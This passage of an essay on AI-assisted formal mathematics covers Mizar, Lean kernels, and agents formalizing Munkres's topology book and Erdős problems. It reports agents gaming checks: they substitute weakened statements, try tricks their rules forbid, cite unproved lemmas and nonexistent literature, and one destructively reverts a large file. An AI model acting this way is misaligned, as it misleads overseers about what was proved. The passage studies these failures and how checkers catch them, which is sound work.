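A representation can also be logically sound and still bad for learning. Urban and Vyskočil tried a version of MaLARea that selected clauses instead of whole formulas. Provers convert formulas to clauses anyway, which requires removing the phrase "there is". For example, "for every number x there is a prime larger than x" becomes "p(x) is a prime larger than x", where p is a new symbol for a function that picks out such a prime. A similar statement elsewhere may get a different new symbol, q. The conversion program reuses symbols where it can, but it often can't, and a learner that compares formulas by their symbols then misses the similarity.

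The new symbols also interfered with MaLARea's use of countermodels. When MaLARea finds a countermodel, it normally evaluates all available formulas in it, which gives the learner information about what the formulas mean as well as how they are written. But a countermodel that interprets p and not q does not determine whether a clause containing q is true. In the first ten passes over MPTP2078, the clause version solved about 700 problems and the ordinary version about 800.

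Urban and Vyskočil describe a trade-off in splitting formulas into smaller pieces. Smaller pieces allow better focus. If a long definition is split into a dozen clauses and a proof needs only one, the learner can select that clause without giving the prover the rest. But splitting can also destroy similarities that the learner depends on. They conclude that the choice of representation matters a great deal for performance and that an inconsistent one "can be fatal". Inconsistency is also harder to notice than poorly chosen clauses, because a contradiction raises the number of solved problems, while poor clauses lower it and lead a developer to look for the cause.

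### Independent checks

A second system can guard against both kinds of error by checking the first system's work. *Automated Reasoning and Presentation Support for Formalizing Mathematics in Mizar* (2010) recommends this cross-verification to users who suspect either a bug in Mizar or a gap in the translation.

Automated provers can check Mizar proofs because the proofs consist of small steps. A whole theorem may be too hard for a prover, but Mizar's checker is fast and deliberately limited, so a step it accepts is usually easy. E and SPASS together usually proved more than 95% of these steps. With better premise selection, they proved all but 14 of 6,765. For the 252 problems of the MPTP Challenge, MPTP translated the complete Mizar proofs, and the program GDV checked that their steps fitted together, including where a proof makes a temporary assumption. Using E, SPASS and MaLARea, GDV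 confirmed 99.8% of the steps.

The remaining 0.2% need not be errors, since a prover can fail on a correct step. MPTP translated the steps, so the check was not fully independent of it, but a hidden contradiction is less likely to affect the check when each step relies on only a few facts. The larger limitation was scale, as Urban and Vyskočil still listed cross-verification of the whole library as future work.

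*The QED Manifesto* called for a more direct approach in 1994, with a foundation that fits into a few pages of mathematics and several essentially independent programs to check proofs against it. Lean now has both. Every proof must pass its kernel, the small core of the system, and users can also export a proof in full detail for other programs to check. These programs don't have to search for anything, so no steps should remain undecided the way some did with Mizar.

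De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, both work on Lean and report that flaws came to light in its kernel in 2026. Breitner adds that the same happened with other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might look for such a flaw instead of writing the proof its user wanted. Breitner calls this concern theoretical and has not seen an agent try it unless somebody explicitly asked it to.

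Lean's developers responded with more and better checkers. A public test, the Lean Kernel Arena, runs them on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. By December 2026 it covered 36 checkers. Lean itself now ships with four kernels besides the official one. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it accepts no false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof's assurance is somewhat circular, since the official kernel checked it. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain a fault, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and prove that the translation follows the same checking method. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so a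 second check now takes little time.

Three kernels checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released in November 2026, which AI wrote in 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026) recorded the results on the day of its release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Two independently written kernels accepted the full exported proof, and a third accepted each of its 175,187 compiled modules, so an error in the proof would have gone undetected only if all three had missed it.

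### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

All these checkers work on the same formula, so their agreement can't show that the formula means what its author intended. *The QED Manifesto* had warned that no machine could settle this and that experts in each field would have to agree that the definitions were right.

This was a minor worry in the Mizar experiments, because people had written the theorems and the machine only had to prove them. It is more serious in autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into checked formal mathematics. There the machine writes the statement as well as the proof, so it could pass the check by proving an easier statement than the one in the text.

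Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, met this problem when he had AI coding agents formalize a topology textbook in the proof assistant Megalodon. Early on, the agents sometimes wrote a placeholder or a special case where the book had a general theorem. Urban considered this dangerous because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the agents might later build on a simplified statement as if it were the real theorem. He told them to be very cautious about this, and once or twice had them search for and remove such inaccuracies. When he once made finishing one proof their "singular goal", they began to try tricks that his rules normally forbade. They finished the proof after he told them to keep to the rules.

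Some weakened statements remained. The textbook states that the product of finitely many connected spaces is connected, and that the same holds for compact spaces, but the formal versions Urban lists beside these theorems cover only two spaces. The general theorems follow easily by induction, adding one space at a time, but a later proof that needs one of them can't simply cite the formal version. ChatGPT, which assessed the major results for Urban's write-up, praised the connectedness theorem for its "correct induction on finite products", although a statement about two spaces needs no such induction. Urban had warned that the assessment might be wrong in various ways, and this example is a good reason not to rely on another language model alone to check formal statements against the textbook.

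Human review is at least manageable, because a reader can skip the proofs. Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with the same book in *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL*, and they assessed the formalization's mathematical adequacy separately from the completeness of its proofs. Of their 85,472 lines, a reviewer mainly needs to compare 195 theorems and 199 definitions with the book, and a comment on each gives its place there.

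Machines can help find bad statements, even if they cannot certify good ones. Jiang and colleagues describe an audit of five collections of Lean test problems and their variants, which raised 4,833 flags and mechanically confirmed 398 defects. Some statements had counterexamples. Others were vacuous, typically because their assumptions could never all be true, so a prover could "solve" them much as MaLARea solved the Isabelle problems.

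It is safer for people to settle the statement before the machine starts. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before the Riemann proof, sets out four tests for interpreting claims that a proof has been checked in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities applied them to the Riemann proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026): the statement must be right, the code must compile, it must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had exactly that statement. Few results get this much attention. When the blog post appeared, nobody had yet systematically applied such tests to the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October, about 45% of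 which came with some Lean code.

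## The research agenda and how far it has been carried out

Urban and Vyskočil ended their essay with a list of work still to do. Some of it was maintenance on their tools for Mizar. The more ambitious items were programs that invent lemmas and conjectures, automated reasoning in other sciences, and autoformalization.

### Plans for Mizar

Urban and Vyskočil wanted to improve how MPTP encodes arithmetic and to translate provers' proofs into Mizar proofs. In 2012 the only tool for such translation was a basic one for Otter's output, and its results were far less readable than the proofs in the Mizar library. They also hoped to have provers check the entire library and then to transfer the detailed proofs to other proof assistants. A Mizar wiki with built-in provers was already under way. It is unclear how far these four plans got after 2012, and there may well be later work on them.

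Three of these plans now have counterparts in other systems. The tool that connects Vampire to Lean turns Vampire's answers into Lean proofs, and con-leche rechecks all of Mathlib in under two minutes. According to Urban, Megalodon's wiki immediately turns any formalization that passes the checker into linked web pages.

The plan for higher-order logic has been partly carried out. First-order logic cannot express "for every property", which the general principle of mathematical induction needs. The essay suggested either translating such statements into the set theory Quaife had used, where a class can stand for a property, or switching to provers for higher-order logic. Urban and three colleagues took the second approach, but for Megalodon rather than Mizar. Since 2024 Megalodon has had a command that passes a problem to a higher-order prover such as a version of Vampire. It cannot yet turn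 the prover's answer into a Megalodon proof, so the user has to trust the prover.

### Conjectures and other sciences

The essay also proposed extracting useful lemmas from proofs, creating conjectures and defining new notions. A program that could do all this would begin to answer Fearnley-Sander's question of who makes the next theory. Urban has worked on conjecturing since 2020, but some of the most concrete results come from Google DeepMind. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's agents for writing Lean proofs. One agent proved a 1996 conjecture about networks from Graffiti, a program that generates conjectures. In another project, experiments with DeepMind's AlphaEvolve helped researchers formulate two variants of a famous conjecture about networks, and the agent proved one of them.

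People still chose these problems and connected the programs. Jiang and colleagues list generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for the field, so in 2026 this part of the agenda was still largely open.

Urban and Vyskočil expected automated reasoning to become one of the strongest methods in other sciences once enough formal knowledge existed. The examples so far come from physics. The DeepMind team worked with the physicist Mario Krenn to resolve several conjectures about which many-particle quantum states linear optics can produce. *Lean Atlas* (2026) cites a Lean formalization in particle physics that revealed an error in the literature. Both cases concern mathematical questions that arose in physics. This is narrower than what Urban and Vyskočil imagined, a program that reasons over a large formal store of scientific knowledge.

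### Autoformalization from 2012 to 2025

According to Urban and Vyskočil, most people regarded the automatic formalization of mathematical papers as "rather science fiction". They compared this to the attitude towards automated proving over large libraries before the first experiments of 2003, and proposed the same remedy, which was to guide the vast search with knowledge extracted from problems already solved. Provers would filter the results. For example, a textbook sentence can often be read in several ways, and if the next line of the proof follows from only one reading, that reading is probably right.

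In 2014, Urban, Vyskočil and two colleagues started a project to learn such translation from pairs of matching informal and formal texts. Urban thinks he probably coined the term "auto-formalization" in a talk that year. He estimated that the technology would become usable in 25 years, or about 2039.

Urban became more optimistic in 2018, when neural networks translated surprisingly well between Mizar and mathematical prose that a program had generated from it. From 2020, companies with far larger budgets entered the field, and he mostly turned to other work. He occasionally asked ChatGPT to formalize the same four-page paper, but at first it was not very good at long, deep work. In late 2025 his colleague Zar Goertzel formalized the paper in about 13,000 lines of Lean, using the coding agent Claude Code. Reports of such progress prompted Urban to try formalizing a whole textbook.

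### A topology textbook in two weeks

Urban chose James Munkres's topology textbook, of which his source covered 241 pages in 39 sections. He gave the agents a small core library by Megalodon's developer, Chad Brown, which defines sets and the real numbers. He had removed most of its proofs to make it easier to study, but left several as examples. In the main phase, the work went round a simple loop:

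1. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running ChatGPT 5.2, reads a file of rules and chooses what to work on.
2. It writes definitions, statements or proofs into one long file, marking any gap with "admit".
3. It runs Megalodon, which prints nothing if the file is correct, and repairs whatever errors appear.
4. It saves a numbered backup, a summary of the changes and a list of theorems that still depend on unproved ones.
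5. When the agent stops, a script sends it the same short prompt again.

Urban estimates that the script sent this prompt between 1,000 and 2,000 times in two weeks. He revised the rules as things went wrong. After the agent reverted to an old version and lost 9,000 lines, more than a day's work, he made it compare each backup's size with that of the previous one. In other rules, he told it to stop looking for easy exercises and to finish the major theorems.

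The project began on 21 November 2025, and the first 30,000 lines took about a month on $20-a-month subscriptions. Urban then switched to a $200 subscription. Between 22 December and 4 January the agent wrote about 130,000 lines, using about $100 worth of the subscription. By then the formalization had more than 1,500 lemmas and theorems and covered a large part of the book.

The price reflects what OpenAI charges subscribers more than what the computing is worth, so someone paying by use could not count on formalizing a textbook for $100. Urban ran a tool that estimates the cost of the calls, and its hourly readings rose from $1,918 to $2,576 over 50 hours. These appear to be a running total, in which case about two days of work would have cost $658 at metered rates. Urban gives no metered total for the two weeks and wonders what business policy explains the gap between the subscription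 price and the metered cost.

The longest proof was for the main step of the Tietze extension theorem. The theorem starts with a continuous function f from a closed part A of a suitable space to an interval, say from −1 to 1, and extends it to a continuous function on the whole space. The usual proof does this by repeated correction. A function g₁ on the whole space comes within 2/3 of f everywhere on A, g₂ reduces the remaining error, and after n corrections

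> |f − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)| ≤ (2/3)ⁿ on A.

The infinite sum therefore equals f on A. Proving that the sum is continuous requires facts about uniform convergence, which the textbook does not supply at that point. Tietze's theorem is in section 35, and the book defines complete metric spaces only in section 43. The agent tried to move the material it needed forward, but Megalodon rejected this because a definition then came after the place where it was needed. For almost four hours the agent had been adding correction terms one at a time, up to the twelfth, and the unfinished proof had grown from 865 lines to 5,408. Twelve terms still leave an error of up to 0.008, and no finite number of terms removes the error completely.

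The agent then worked out how to put the prerequisites before section 35, and finished the proof at 10,369 lines. The full effort took about 20 hours. Urban regards the missing material as a large gap in the textbook that could seriously delay a human formalizer too, though a person would hardly have written out the eleventh and twelfth terms.

### What the agents needed

The experiment supports Urban's old belief in loops between learning and checking. A language model that often makes mistakes produced two weeks of usable work because the checker, Megalodon, kept rejecting those mistakes. But the experiment included no comparison run without the checker, and the models had improved a great deal since his earlier attempts.

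This loop also differs from MaLARea's in that Urban did not retrain the model on the proofs it found. The agent kept what it learned in its session history and in the files it wrote. Twice the history grew too large for the agent to continue, and Urban replaced it with a copy from 18 December. The work still went well afterward, which suggests that the agent depended more on the files and its original training than on the recent history it had lost.

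That original training is a problem for the essay's central claim. Urban stresses that Megalodon is almost unknown and that the models had seen very little of it, so they must have learned most of their skill from other material, such as ordinary mathematical writing, computer programs and perhaps libraries in other proof assistants. A learner evidently doesn't need a large library in the system it will use, but the experiment can't show whether it needs one in another system, because nobody removed Lean or Isabelle from the training data.

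AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialized prover for Lean, was trained in a way closer to what the essay proposed. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, it first learned to imitate proof steps from human-written formal libraries such as Mathlib, and then trained on a large collection of automatically formalized problems.

In the topology project, Urban wrote scripts to pass Megalodon's smaller problems to the automated provers, hoping to save the language model some work, but this was not very useful. He thought that, among other things, the setup lacked premise selection, the subject of his experiments twenty years earlier.

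Agents have also formalized some research papers, which are harder to formalize than textbooks. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized two papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, proving all seven target theorems in about 27,000 lines of Lean. A commercial agent, Aristotle, failed on both papers after tens of hours, so success still depended on how people had organized the work.

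### Solving open problems

In the largest test of finding new proofs rather than formalizing known ones, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on all 353 open Erdős problems that had Lean statements at the time. The agent solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars each.

One of the nine, problem 125, concerns set A, the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and set B, the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums a + b make up a positive share of all numbers in the long run, even at the points where they are scarcest. A power of 3 is sometimes close to a power of 4. When both are approximately N, the members of A below N reach only about N/2 and those of B only about N/3, so hardly any sums lie between 5N/6 and N. The agent used such coincidences repeatedly to thin out the sums, and proved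 that their share at the scarcest points falls to zero.

In this agent, several copies of Google's Gemini model wrote partial proofs and could ask AlphaProof to fill individual gaps. Since Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, a cheaper model ranked the unfinished ones so that the Gemini copies could build on the most promising. Afterwards the team tried a basic agent on the nine solved problems. Gemini wrote a proof, Lean checked it, and Gemini used the error messages to try again.

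The basic agent solved all nine problems. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but cost roughly twice as much on the rest. The basic agent was tested only on problems the elaborate agent had already solved, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 353 it would have solved by itself. The quoted costs also leave out the 344 failures. Still, neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller language models solved any of the nine, so a strong general model apparently mattered more than specialized training in Lean.

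The check was necessary because of how the agent failed. It often relied on one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, even when its instructions forbade this, and sometimes on results "from the literature" that did not exist. Lean would not have accepted either as a finished proof.

The successes were concentrated in areas where Mathlib is mature, and Tsoukalas and colleagues add that problems in these areas often split into manageable parts. If Mathlib's coverage is part of the reason for the successes, a good library is still valuable to build on, even for a model that learned most of its mathematics elsewhere.

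### Cheap formalization and libraries people use

Urban concluded from his experiment that formalization might become easy and ubiquitous in 2026, whichever proof assistant people chose. He thought it quite possible that most reasonably written textbooks and papers would have formal versions by the end of the year, though he said the method might run into limits. He called the future of the field "quite open and democratic", and suggested that some devotees of a popular proof assistant were being unrealistic.

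In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also want nearly all of mathematics formalized, and they expect AI to do much of the work. But they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They argue that when a theorem is not in doubt, a formal proof is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics, and a bad formalization is worse than none.

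They give two examples from Lean. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. formalized results on sphere packing that another team was already working on. That team found that cleaning up the AI-generated code wasn't worth the effort, so it discarded the code and started again, still with plenty of help from AI. Anthropic later announced that Claude had formally verified Fermat's last theorem in 13 million lines, written over 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a formalization of a more modern proof, praised the result and continued with his own.

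Urban's project gives some support to this concern. Its list of long proofs includes a 563-line proof about Cauchy sequences of real numbers and a 531-line proof whose name marks it as an "early" version of the same theorem, although he had instructed the agent to avoid duplicates. Anyone extending the library would have to work out which to use. Urban would presumably answer that agents can tidy up too, since he kept the finished proofs open to editing partly so that language models could reorganize them.

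The sphere-packing case counts against relying on this, since experts with AI assistance preferred to start over. But it is one case from early 2026, and tidying may become easy as quickly as proving did. Avigad and colleagues make the stronger point that, in the meantime, a huge, poor formalization can discourage people from making a good one. They also accept that checking correctness alone is sometimes valuable. The Lean proof of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, left little doubt about the result, although the written proof was mostly incomprehensible.

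### Quaife's prediction

Quaife's prediction of 1992 named two problems, and AI has now helped to prove one of them. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, which takes complex numbers as inputs. Apart from some details about where ζ is defined, it says:

> If ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2.

In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding the theory of this function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved that statement in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof.

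The method has little in common with Otter's, in which the program searched mechanically while Quaife chose the theorems and adjusted the weights. Claude is a general language model that proposes whole arguments and writes them as code, and Lean's kernel does no searching. Lean's logic also handles mathematical induction and functions of functions, the two things McCune thought prevented Otter from handling number theory and calculus. Quaife correctly expected that machines would get this far and that cheaper computing would help, but they did not get there through improvements to provers like Otter.

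The new proof also draws on a large body of existing theory, as Fearnley-Sander had said a great theorem must. Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, a library that people built over years and still maintain carefully. This is good evidence that such libraries are valuable, and it supports the position of Avigad and colleagues more than the idea that any proof assistant will do.

Quaife had looked forward to "endless fun" for people in the automated development of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on the day of the proof's release that nobody yet understood its many steps, and that Alpöge's attempts to get a readable version from Claude had produced over 250,000 pages. The mathematician Maksym Radziwill objected that such a proof does not answer "why?". On the same day Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page manuscript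 by Alessandro Masullo that proposes a proof, produced without AI, of a more general hypothesis. Many number theorists were withholding judgement because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed.

Goldbach's conjecture, the other problem Quaife named, still appears to be open. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), a preprint posted on 4 December, treats it as unproved and shows how easily someone could fake a proof. Karazoupis wrote a Lean statement that resembles the conjecture but replaces exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 counts as 0. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the statement for every even number from 6 onwards, and six kernels accepted the proof.
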